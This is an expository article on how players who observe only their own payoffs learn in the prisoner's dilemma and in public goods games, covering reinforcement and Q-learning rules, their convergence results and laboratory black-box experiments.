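# Cooperation among myopic learners who observe only their own payoffs

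## The games, the players and what each can see

In game theory, a learning rule is a procedure that a player in a repeated game uses to choose the next action based on what has happened so far. Many learning rules assume that the player knows the payoffs for every combination of actions and observes what the others do. A payoff-only learner knows only its own past actions and the payoff that followed each one, so it can do little more than repeat actions that led to high payoffs and drop those that did not.

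In many ordinary situations, people observe only their own payoffs. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young 2008) gives the example of commuters choosing a route to work. Each driver adds to the congestion the others face, but no driver knows which routes the others take or how those routes affect the length of the trip. Firms in a crowded market are in much the same position, as are traders in a financial market, who probably could not list the other participants.

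Economists usually want to know whether learners of this kind learn to play a best response, the action with the highest payoff given what the others are doing now. In a social dilemma, all players do better if all cooperate, but each can have a reason to defect, so a learner who gets better at responding may help make everyone worse off.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The running example uses these payoffs for the player whose choice is in the left-hand column:

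| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

T, R, P and S stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). Researchers often require 2R > T + S as well, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 4.

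Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, use the same four numbers to simulate players who observe only their own choices and payoffs. They identify two motives for defecting in a social dilemma. Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating with one (T > R), and fear is present when cooperating with a defector earns less than defecting against one (P > S). Chicken has only greed, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. In the running example, T − R and P − S both equal 1.

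Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q), which is 3q + 1. Defecting earns 1 more whatever q is, so it is the dominant action, the best response to anything the other player might do. If the other player cooperates instead of defecting, the player's payoff rises by 3, whichever action the player takes. The payoff therefore depends more on the other player's choice than on the player's own, which makes it harder to learn from payoffs alone.

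A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. The one-round game has only one, in which both players defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each. Results about learning often use a slightly looser condition, the ε-equilibrium. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) defines this as a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. In the running example, a player who cooperates with probability p earns on average exactly p less per round than by always defecting. So for any ε below 1, the players are in an ε-equilibrium exactly when each cooperates with probability at most ε. A theorem showing that learners get close to equilibrium in this game therefore also shows that they rarely cooperate.

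The definition of equilibrium doesn't specify how players reach one. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, describe a classroom game in which each student picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everybody picks 0. Real students average about 30 on the first attempt, and a student who works out the equilibrium and picks 0 loses. If the class plays repeatedly and sees the numbers, the picks move towards 0 even if nobody thinks ahead.

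A player is "myopic" here if it chooses for the current round's payoff and ignores how its action will affect what others do later. A player can know the whole payoff table and still be myopic. Comparing such a player with a learner that sees only its own payoffs isolates the effect of the missing information.

### The linear public goods game

Many of the experiments use a game for larger groups. Each of n players receives a budget B and contributes some part of it, c, to a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a rate of return e and divides the result equally, whoever gave. Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in a Black Box*, write the payoff of player i as

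payoff of i = (B − cᵢ) + (e/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The fraction e/n is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount a contributor gets back from each unit contributed. Contributing one unit therefore changes the contributor's own payoff by MPCR − 1. If the MPCR is below 1, every unit contributed lowers that payoff, so contributing nothing is the dominant action. If e is also above 1, the group still gains from every unit, and the game is a social dilemma.

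In the dilemma that Nax and colleagues ran, groups of four had 40 units each and a rate of return of 1.6, for a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4. If nobody contributes, each player ends the round with 40. If all contribute everything, each gets 64. A lone free-rider among three full contributors gets 88, and a lone contributor among three free-riders gets 16. These four payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma.

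The resemblance is exact in the two-person case. If each player has 4 units, the MPCR is 0.75, and each must contribute all or nothing, the four possible payoffs are 7, 6, 4 and 3. Subtracting 3 from each gives the payoffs in the running example. The larger game also lets players contribute only some of their units, and it has more players, whose contributions can hide the effect of one's own.

### Four levels of information

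A fully informed player knows the payoff table, including what the others earn in each case, and sees every move.

At the next level down, a player knows its own payoffs and sees what the others do, but does not know their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. They regard this as a natural restriction, since it is much easier to observe what people do than why they do it. They show that no uncoupled process of the smooth, deterministic kind they studied can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games. But they point out that uncoupled processes do reach equilibrium in some special families, including games that players can solve by eliminating dominated actions. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game. Defecting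 yields 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so a player can find its best response without knowing the other's payoffs.

Foster and Young call a rule radically uncoupled if it depends on neither the opponent's actions nor the opponent's payoffs. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, uses the terms completely uncoupled and payoff-based. In that paper, an uncoupled player chooses using everyone's past actions and its own payoff function, whereas a completely uncoupled player does not know its payoff function and has only the sequence of its own actions and realised payoffs.

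Suppose a player cooperates twice and receives 3, then 0. A player who knows the payoff table can tell from the 0 that the other player defected, because a player's four possible payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma all differ. A learner who sees only its own payoffs knows just that the same action yielded 3 before and 0 now. Another player may have switched actions, the payoffs may be random, or the rules may have changed, and the learner can't tell which from its record.

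At the lowest level, the player does not know that anyone else is there. The inputs are the same as at the previous level, so any payoff-only rule can run unaltered, and the distinction makes no difference to the mathematics. It may matter with people, because someone who suspects a partner can try to guess the game. Experimenters address this with a black-box treatment, in which people choose and see their own payoff but learn nothing about the game or the other players. Nax and colleagues separated subjects who began in the black box from those who entered it after playing the explained version. They called the second case a "grey box", since those subjects might suppose that the hidden game was like the one they had just played.

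| Player | Knows own payoff table | Sees others' moves | Knows others' payoffs | Knows others exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Uncoupled | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Payoff-only, aware of others | no | no | no | yes |
| Payoff-only, unaware of others | no | no | no | no |

Ozdaglar and colleagues study another combination, in which players see the opponent's actions but do not know their own payoff function. Laboratory studies often mix the levels. Public goods experiments, for example, typically show people both their groupmates' decisions and their own earnings, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of information.

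### Two fully informed benchmarks

A myopic best responder who knows the payoff table defects in every round, whatever the other player does. Two such players each earn 1 per round.

A forward-looking player can do better, because it can make its future behaviour depend on what the other does now. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. In experiments δ is usually the probability that the game goes on for another round. Suppose the other player follows a strategy called Grim: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. Cooperating throughout is worth

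R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

while defecting now brings T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiply both by 1 − δ. Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the running payoffs, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. A defector gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, so defection doesn't pay if each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. The threat is credible because permanent defection is a best response to permanent defection. But it works only if the same two players keep meeting, which they don't under random matching. Dal Bó and Fréchette reach the same condition with rescaled payoffs.

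Cooperation becomes possible once δ reaches the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ. The formula also leaves out S, although a player unsure of the other will surely worry about getting 0. Dal Bó and Fréchette address this worry with a stricter test, in which Grim must still be the better choice when the other player is equally likely to play Grim or always defect. In the running example, this requires δ of at least 1/2.

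Behaviour in the laboratory loosely fits both conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, who played one repeated game after another. By the seventh game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the opening round where theory allows cooperation in equilibrium, compared with 14% where it does not. For payoffs equivalent to the running example, they estimate that opening-round cooperation in the fifteenth game is about 20% when the chance of another round is 0.105, 50% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.895. Informed people therefore resemble the myopic benchmark when another round is unlikely, and move towards the forward-looking one as another round becomes more likely.

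A learner that sees only its own payoffs cannot reach either benchmark by the same reasoning. It has no payoff table to show which action is dominant, and if it does not know that another player exists, it has nobody to threaten. If such learners still cooperate, something other than Grim must explain it.

### Two questions, and a control

Does a payoff-only learner end up defecting nearly all the time, as the myopic best responder does? If not, does it end up cooperating?

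These are separate questions, even though more of one action means less of the other, because a learner can fail to find the best response without learning to cooperate. A player who learns nothing and tosses a coin every round cooperates half the time, and two such players earn 2 each on average, midway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. An average cooperation rate of 50% could therefore come from players like these or from a population in which half the pairs have settled on cooperating and the other half on defecting.

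The word "success" can also mislead, because much of the theory measures it by closeness to Nash equilibrium. By that standard, a rule succeeds if it takes both players to mutual defection, where each earns 1, and fails if it leaves them at mutual cooperation, where each earns 3.

When contributions to a public good fall during an experiment, people may be learning that they earn more by keeping the money, or they may have understood the game from the start and be losing patience with free-riders. A game with a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) above 1 helps distinguish these explanations, because contributing everything is then the dominant action and is also best for the group. A learner who follows its own payoffs should therefore contribute more over time.

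Nax and colleagues also ran this version, with a rate of return of 6.4 and so an MPCR of 1.6. The contributor gains 0.6 from each unit contributed, whereas in the dilemma the contributor loses 0.6, so the incentive is equally strong but favors contributing.

In the control game, someone who understands the payoffs should contribute everything from the first round, whether out of self-interest or goodwill. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled ten games of this type with 255 participants and found that first-round contributions averaged 66%. Confusion or spite can explain why players held back the other third, but generosity cannot.

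A weakness of the control is that its incentive is much harder to detect than the dilemma's, although the two are equally strong. In both games, a player's own choice moves their payoff by at most 24 units. The three groupmates can move it by up to 192 units in the control, where the MPCR is 1.6, but by only 48 in the dilemma, where the MPCR is 0.4. Contributions that barely rise in the control are therefore weak evidence that people are not learning from their payoffs.

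## How averaging one's own payoffs can stand in for a best response

A payoff-only learner can't look up its best response in a payoff table, but it can record the payoffs it receives from each action and average them. In the running example, if the other player cooperates with a constant probability q, the payoffs from cooperating average 3q over time, which is the same figure that a fully informed player who knew q would calculate from the table. The learner can therefore use these averages without knowing the table or seeing the other player's moves, but only under conditions that theorists took some time to identify.

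### Estimating and choosing

The learner holds one estimate for each action, V(C) for cooperating and V(D) for defecting. After each round it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the payoff it received:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate).

The step α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1/n at an action's nth trial, the estimate is the plain average of all the payoffs from that action. A fixed α gives recent payoffs more weight. Suppose V(C) and V(D) are both 2 and α is 0.1. If the learner defects and receives 4, V(D) rises to 2.2. If it then cooperates and receives 0, V(C) falls to 1.8.

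A learner that always took the action with the higher estimate could stop learning after a single round. Suppose both estimates start at 0, and the learner happens to cooperate first and receives 3. V(C) is now above 0 and stays there, because no payoff in the game is negative. V(D) is still 0, so the learner never defects and never finds out that defecting has a higher payoff.

A smoothed best response prevents this by giving every action some chance. The usual version is the logit rule:

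probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp((V(D) − V(C))/τ)).

The learner chooses almost at random when the temperature τ is high, and nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate when τ is low. For example, if its estimates are 1.8 for cooperating and 2.2 for defecting, and τ is 0.5, it cooperates with probability 31%.

Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games*, describe two ways to derive this formula. In one, the player maximises its expected payoff plus a bonus, scaled by τ, for spreading its choices evenly. In the other, the player adds random noise to each estimate and picks the action with the highest total. For a certain noise distribution, the two give the same probabilities, so the formula can describe either deliberate exploration or error.

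### A gap that the other player cannot change

In the running example, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields 3q + 1, so the gap is 1 for every q. Once the estimates are accurate, the logit rule therefore gives a cooperation rate of 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), whatever the partner does.

| Temperature | Cooperation rate | Rounds per cooperative choice | Average payoff if both learn this way |
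|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 3.7 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8.4 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 56 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | about 22,000 | 1.00 |

A player who cooperates with probability p gives up exactly p per round, so two learners at temperature 0.5 are in an ε-equilibrium with ε of about 0.12. Each cooperative choice lowers the learner's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so when both explore, both earn more than the 1 each that perfect best responders would get. A cooperation rate of 12%, or even 27%, does not show that such learners have learned to cooperate.

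The gap is constant in this example only because T − R equals P − S. In general it is q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S), which varies with q but stays positive in any prisoner's dilemma. In other games it can change sign. A resting point is a pair of strategies in which each is a smoothed best response to the other. Researchers call this a quantal response equilibrium, a logit equilibrium or a Nash distribution. Here, "smoothed equilibrium" refers to all three.

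According to *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023), a smoothed equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero, and every player chooses at random as it rises without limit. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) gives a bound for temperatures in between. In a two-player game with at most A actions each, a temperature of ε/(2 log A) or less keeps the players' combined gain from switching to exact best responses below ε. With two actions and a temperature of 0.5, the bound on this gain is 0.69. The actual gain in the running example is 0.24, so the bound holds but is loose.

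Smoothing also has a more basic purpose. Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, show that players who choose from estimated values cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium, but can reach a smoothed one. Many games have equilibria in which players must randomise in exact proportions between actions with the same expected payoff. A player who looks only for the highest estimate therefore cannot tell what the proportions should be.

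### Out-of-date estimates

The learner updates its estimate of an action's payoff only when it takes that action. At a cooperation rate of 12%, it updates V(D) in about seven rounds out of eight and V(C) in about one. This does no harm while the partner's behaviour is steady, since both estimates eventually reach the right values, but it matters when the partner's behaviour changes.

Suppose the partner has been cooperating 60% of the time and drops to 10%. The true values of cooperating and defecting fall from 1.8 and 2.8 to 0.3 and 1.3. With a fixed step of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, V(D) falls quickly, while V(C) still mostly reflects payoffs from before the drop. If each estimate moves by its average amount in every round, after ten rounds V(D) has dropped to about 1.96 but V(C) only to about 1.51. The gap between the estimates has shrunk to 0.45, and the learner's cooperation rate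 has risen from 12% to 29%. It cooperates more because its partner has become less cooperative, although its best response has not changed.

Leslie and Collins correct for this by dividing the step by the probability with which the learner chose the action. If it cooperates one time in eight, V(C) moves eight times as far on each occasion. Both estimates then move at the same average speed:

average change in V(C) = α × (3q − V(C))

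average change in V(D) = α × (3q + 1 − V(D)).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the average change in the estimated gap, α × (1 − gap), which does not depend on the partner's behaviour. The estimated gap therefore tends towards 1 even if the partner is erratic or responds to everything the learner does, provided the two choose simultaneously. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the noise dies away and the learner ends up at 12% cooperation against any partner, even one playing Grim, with whom steady cooperation would have earned 3 in every round. The learner estimates the one-round incentive correctly but, being myopic, ignores the larger long-run payoff.

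The correction gives single payoffs a lot of weight. With α at 0.1 and a cooperation rate of 12%, one cooperative round moves V(C) 84% of the way to that round's payoff. If the rate is below 10%, the adjusted step exceeds 1 and the estimate overshoots. Donmez and Sayin (2024), in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, cap the adjusted step at 1, which keeps every estimate within the range of the payoffs. As α shrinks, the cap eventually stops having any effect.

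### The convergence theorem and the prisoner's dilemma

Leslie and Collins call the corrected algorithm individual Q-learning, after the "Q-values" that machine-learning researchers estimate for actions. They prove that the players' strategies converge to a smoothed equilibrium with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in two-player partnership games, where both always receive the same payoff. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) adds the condition that the game have only countably many Nash equilibria.

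The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, though it is neither zero-sum nor a partnership. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. In the running example, the number of players who defect is a potential, because a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1, whatever the other does, and the number of defectors also rises by 1.

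Every symmetric game with two players and two actions has a potential. One such potential is 0 when both players cooperate, T − R when exactly one defects, and (T − R) + (P − S) when both do. These values work because the first player to defect gains T − R and the second gains P − S. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest at mutual defection, where the players' total payoff is lowest, so it does not measure how well they are doing.

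If both players received the potential as their payoff, the game would be a partnership. The real payoffs differ from the potential by an amount that depends only on the other player's move, which is 3 if the other cooperates and −1 if the other defects. Once the correction has made both estimates move at the same speed, this amount shifts them together and leaves the average gap unchanged. That is why Donmez and Sayin, and *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (2023), can describe the theorem as covering two-player potential games. On that reading, the theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma, and the short calculation of the gap gives the same answer without the general theorem.

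Coucheney and colleagues object that the proof assumes the estimates stay bounded, which is hard to verify when the algorithm divides by probabilities that can become very small. The cap on the step removes this difficulty. With estimates between 0 and 4 and a temperature of 0.5, the learner cooperates with a probability of at least 0.03%, so the correction multiplies a step by at most about 3,000.

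Donmez and Sayin also extend the theorem to larger groups in which each player's payoff is a sum of pairwise parts and the game is zero-sum or has a potential. The linear public goods game qualifies because it has a potential and a player's payoff is the sum of what it keeps, what its own contribution returns to it, and a separate amount from each groupmate's contribution. With the marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4 that Nax and colleagues used, the potential is −0.6 times the group's total contribution. Learners in this game therefore end up contributing almost nothing at a low temperature. At a temperature of 10 units, a logit player with 40 units to divide would still contribute about 12 on average, only because it explores.

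The same paper models these learners alongside better-informed ones, including players who see the moves of some opponents but not others. A player who sees everyone follows smoothed fictitious play, keeping a running average of the others' actions and playing a smoothed best response to it. A player who sees nobody follows individual Q-learning. Donmez and Sayin prove that in either case, for the games their theorem covers, the player's estimates approach the payoffs one would calculate from the others' average behaviour. In their simulations, players who could see more moves converged considerably faster.

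The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the learner can recover from any bad start, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise eventually averages out. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions. The theorem describes the limit of such a process but gives no estimate of how many rounds it takes.

### Reinforcement without estimates

An older family of rules adjusts the probability of each action directly, without estimates. One of them, the Cross rule, uses payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement* (Ianni, 2012) describes its update as a weighted average of the player's current probabilities and certainty of repeating the last action, with the payoff as the weight on certainty. If an action chosen with probability x yields a payoff of u, its probability becomes x + u(1 − x), and every other action's probability is multiplied by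 1 − u.

Adding 1 to each payoff in the running example and dividing by 10 gives T = 0.5, R = 0.4, P = 0.2 and S = 0.1. A player who starts at 50%, cooperates and meets a cooperator goes to 70% cooperation. A player who cooperates and meets a defector also becomes more likely to cooperate, going to 55%, because every payoff counts as encouragement. Defecting simply brings more encouragement on average. If p is the player's probability of cooperating, its average change per round is

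p(1 − p) × (payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting) = −0.1 × p(1 − p).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for a population in which types with above-average success increase their share. Börgers and Sarin's *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* compares a learning rule of this kind with a model of biological evolution and gives conditions under which the learning process follows the replicator path in the continuous-time limit, where rounds come very close together and each changes the probabilities very little.

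On the replicator path, the probability of a dominated action falls to zero as long as the player starts with some chance of playing each action. In the running example, the odds of cooperating shrink by about a tenth per round whatever the partner does, so a player who starts with a 50% chance of cooperating is down to 1% after 46 rounds.

Single runs can end quite differently. Suppose both players start with a 50% chance of defecting and both cooperate. Each one's probability of defecting falls to 0.3, then to 0.18 if they cooperate again, and keeps shrinking by a factor of 0.6 with each further round of cooperation. It falls so fast that the pair has about a 5% chance of cooperating forever from the first round (about 22% for each player, multiplied together), even though the rule's average motion is always towards defection. A player can even end up cooperating forever with a permanent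 defector, though the chance of doing so from the first round is only about 0.3%.

Smaller steps make this much rarer. If all the scaled payoffs are a tenth as large, the chance that a pair cooperates forever from the first round is about 2 in 10 trillion. But the chance never reaches zero, and Ianni stresses that the replicator path reliably approximates the Cross rule only over a finite stretch of time. In the long run the process can end up somewhere entirely different, because its steps do not shrink with experience.

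In a rule associated with Erev and Roth, the steps shrink automatically. The rule works like an urn that holds balls of a different colour for each action. The player draws a ball, takes the matching action, and adds as many balls of that colour as the payoff it receives. As the urn fills, each payoff changes the mix of colours less. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this process has zero probability of converging to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, provided all payoffs are positive and the player starts with balls of every colour.

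The difference lies in how quickly a run of identical choices makes the alternative less likely. After n rounds of mutual cooperation, the chance of drawing a defecting ball is roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all rounds is infinite, so a defection is certain to come eventually. Under the Cross rule, the chance falls geometrically and the sum is finite, so a defection may never come.

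Shrinking steps are not enough by themselves. Hopkins and Posch discuss a variant, due to Arthur, in which the modeller rescales the urn each round so that its size is a constant C times the number of rounds so far. In their example, each player has one action that pays 2 and another that pays 1, whatever the other player does. With C below 1, one or both players can still get stuck on the action that pays 1. Posch had earlier ruled this out when C is larger than every payoff.

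Coucheney and colleagues cite a related finding by Lamberton and co-workers that even a lone player with two actions can converge to the worse one when the steps are 1/n^r with r below 1, and so shrink more slowly than 1/n.

The urn rule can also be extremely slow. Suppose we add 1 to the payoffs of the running example to make them positive, and both players are already defecting most of the time. Cooperating then yields about 1 and defecting about 2, and the cooperation rate falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds played. For the rate to fall from 10% to 1%, n must grow a hundredfold. Adding 9 instead of 1 leaves every incentive unchanged, but n must then grow ten-billion-fold for the same drop. The theorem holds in both cases, but only the first has any chance of describing observable behaviour.

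### Later guarantees

Coucheney and colleagues combine the two approaches in what they call penalty-regulated learning. In its simplest form, the player updates its probabilities much as under the Cross rule, with shrinking steps, and adds a term that pushes them back from certainty. For two actions, the average change in p is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting − T log(p/(1 − p))],

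where T, in this formula only, is the strength of the penalty. The bracket is zero when the odds of cooperating equal exp(−1/T) in the running example. The penalty therefore does the job of the logit temperature, and T = 0.5 again gives 12% cooperation.

The guarantee holds for potential games with any number of players who each observe only their own payoffs, with or without random noise. Play converges with probability 1 to a set of smoothed equilibria, which can be made arbitrarily close to Nash equilibria by making the penalty small enough. The penalty must stay above zero, since without it the lock-in that Lamberton and co-workers found can return. The result also holds when players update at different times or receive their payoffs late, which suits the paper's intended applications, traffic and wireless networks. In a game with several equilibria, the theorem does not determine which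 one the players reach.

A learner choosing an amount, such as how much to contribute, often cannot try every possibility. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018), in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, propose a process for this case. Each player tries a slightly higher or lower amount, chosen at random, and compares payoffs. The player then moves further in that direction if the payoff rose, or the other way if it fell, in proportion to the size of the change. The moves become smaller near zero, so amounts never turn negative. Everyone experiments at the same time, but because the directions are random, the effects of others' experiments on a player's comparisons tend to cancel out.

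The convergence results require smooth payoffs with a single peak in the player's own action, and that if one player's action helps another, the reverse also holds. The process then converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in several large classes of game, including concave games with a single equilibrium. For games whose equilibria are merely isolated from one another, the proof shows only that the process reaches a stable one with positive probability. In one example, the benefits of a public good level off as contributions grow, and each player's best response can be to contribute something, though generally less than would be best for the group.

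Small changes to such a rule can alter the outcome. Bervoets and colleagues contrast their process with one that Huck and co-authors studied, in which competing firms keep changing output in the same direction while profits rise and reverse when profits fall. Those firms reach the cooperative output, which maximises their joint profit, rather than the Nash equilibrium. Bervoets and colleagues suggest that the difference might arise because their own process has a separate exploration stage and moves that vary with the change in payoff.

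None of these results bounds the time that learning takes. Faizal and colleagues bound it for two-player zero-sum games. Their minimal-information players estimate payoffs with the Leslie and Collins correction and gradually shift their strategies towards the smoothed best response. The bound on the number of rounds they need to get within ε of a Nash equilibrium grows roughly as (1/ε)⁸. For fully informed players, who in this model even see the opponent's exact probabilities, it grows as (1/ε)². Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100 with full information and by at least 100 million without it.

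These are upper bounds, so the uninformed players may need less time. They still improve on earlier bounds for this kind of learning, which grew exponentially in 1/ε unless the players explored in some additional way. The proof depends on the zero-sum structure and doesn't extend to the prisoner's dilemma.

### When the approximation is good

The learner has to keep exploring, which conflicts with always choosing the better action. At a temperature of 0.1, the learner in the running example is almost a perfect best responder, but it tries cooperating only once in about 22,000 rounds. If the game changed so that cooperating became the better action, the learner could take that long to notice. At a temperature of 1, it would notice within a few rounds, but it would choose the worse action 27% of the time.

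The estimates must also be unbiased, meaning right on average for the choice the player now faces. Plain averages can be biased even with plenty of data. If a partner copies the learner's previous move, and the learner tends to repeat itself in long streaks, most of the learner's cooperative rounds follow other cooperative rounds and pay 3, while most of its defections pay 1. The averages then make cooperation look better by almost 2, although defecting pays 1 more in any given round. Dividing the step by the current probability of the chosen action removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier.

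Finally, the other players should change slowly compared with the learner's estimates. A fixed step of 0.1 without the correction gives most weight to roughly the last ten trials of an action. At a 12% cooperation rate, ten trials of cooperation take about 84 rounds, and the partner needs to have behaved much the same throughout. This matters less in the running example for a learner that uses the correction, because the gap is constant. In a Stag Hunt, where the best response depends on what the other player is likely to do, an old estimate can favour the wrong action.

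Theorists have several ways to build in this condition. Faizal and colleagues make strategies move more slowly than estimates, by a factor that shrinks with the cube of the temperature. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, had already separated two speeds in a similar way and obtained convergence in two-player zero-sum games and in partnership games of any size. But a player controls only its own speed, and two learners who adapt at the same pace can upset each other's estimates. Leslie and Collins (2005) let the players learn at different rates, and the extended algorithm converges in some games where the basic one does not.

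## When payoffs reveal too little about one's own choice

The convergence theorems imply that a learner's averages eventually become accurate, but most of them do not establish how long that takes. The time depends heavily on how much the learner's payoffs vary for reasons unrelated to its own choices. In the running example, the other player's choice changes a learner's payoff by 3, while the learner's own choice changes it by only 1. Suppose the other player chooses by coin toss every round, and the learner tries each action five times and compares the averages. Cooperating then has a 17% chance of producing the higher average, because the other player may happen to cooperate more often in the five rounds when the learner cooperates than in the five when it defects.

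In a public goods game, a learner who observes only its own payoff sees a single total and cannot separate the effect of its own contribution from that of everyone else's. Suppose three players have 20 coins each and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 0.4. Contributing all 20 coins costs a player 12 coins whatever the others do, while the other two players' contributions can add anywhere from 0 to 16 coins to that player's payoff. Each player ends the round with 24 coins if everyone contributes everything and 20 if everyone keeps everything. A player who remembered only those two rounds would conclude that contributing increases its own payoff.

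### Measuring influence

Burton-Chellew and West propose a simple measure of how much control players have over their own payoffs. For each unit of endowment, a player's own choice can move the payoff by |1 − MPCR|, and the N − 1 groupmates can move it by MPCR × (N − 1). The player's influence is its own share of the total:

influence = |1 − MPCR| / (|1 − MPCR| + MPCR × (N − 1)).

| Group size | MPCR | Own effect | Groupmates' effect | Influence |
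|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 11% |

Moving from 3 players to 12 leaves the cost of contributing unchanged but adds nine people whose choices make that cost harder to detect from one's own payoff. Raising the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the cost but doubles the effect of each groupmate's choice. The running example can be written as a two-person public goods game with an MPCR of 0.75, in which each player has a 25% influence on their own payoff.

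Influence is below 50% in any linear public goods game that is a social dilemma. The measure compares the cost to the contributor, 1 − MPCR, with the benefit to the others, MPCR × (N − 1), and the group gains from a contribution only if the benefit is greater than the cost. So the property that makes the game a dilemma also makes it hard to learn from one's own payoffs.

The measure does not account for how groupmates behave. If they contributed the same amount every round, they would add no noise, and even a player with little influence could find the best response quickly. To see what a learner might face in practice, Burton-Chellew and West simulated a player who made 11 contributions, from nothing to everything in steps of 10%, while the groupmates contributed at random. They calculated the correlation between the player's contributions and payoffs, and averaged it over 10,000 repetitions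 for each of the 47 combinations of group size and MPCR below 1 that they found in published experiments. Each extra 10 percentage points of influence made the correlation more negative by about 0.19. Influence accounted for 73% of the variation in average correlation across the combinations.

Some of the remaining variation comes from group size. If groupmates contribute at random and independently, the long-run correlation is

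−(1 − MPCR) / √((1 − MPCR)² + (N − 1) × MPCR²).

The correlation is about −0.73 for three players at an MPCR of 0.4, −0.41 for twelve players at 0.4, and −0.17 for three players at 0.8. The last two cases have almost the same influence but quite different correlations, because high and low contributions partly cancel out in a larger group. The possible range of the groupmates' total grows in proportion to their number, but its typical spread grows only with the square root of that number.

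### Learning in three black boxes

Burton-Chellew and West then ran a black-box experiment on these three cases with 216 people in Oxford. In each of 16 rounds, participants decided how many of 20 coins to put into a virtual box, and saw how many came out. The instructions described the box as a fixed mathematical function with an element of chance. In fact, each box was a public goods game with fixed groups, and the chance element was the other participants' inputs. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five people mentioned anything social, while more than half wrote that it concerned risk, gambling or investing.

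In the groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4, where influence was 43%, average contributions fell from 46% of the endowment to 15%. In the other two cases, average contributions ended just above 50%. Participants with more influence had more negative correlations between their own contributions and payoffs, as in the simulation.

The groups of 12 compare more cleanly with the easy case, since each coin contributed costs 0.6 in both. With an MPCR of 0.8, a coin costs only 0.2, so those players had both a weaker signal and less reason to stop contributing. However, 72 people make only six groups of 12, and people in the same group affect one another's payoffs, so the result for large groups rests on few independent observations.

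Players also lost money more often in the easy box than in the hard ones. If groupmates put in half their coins, a player who put in all 20 got back 16 on average in the easy box, 32 in the small groups with the higher MPCR, and 52 in the groups of 12. Contributing everything was a mistake in all three, but it looked like a loss only in the easy box to someone who compared the coins they put in with the coins they got back. Part of the faster learning there may therefore reflect a reaction to losses, which the influence measure does not capture.

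### More time, and groupmates who do not learn

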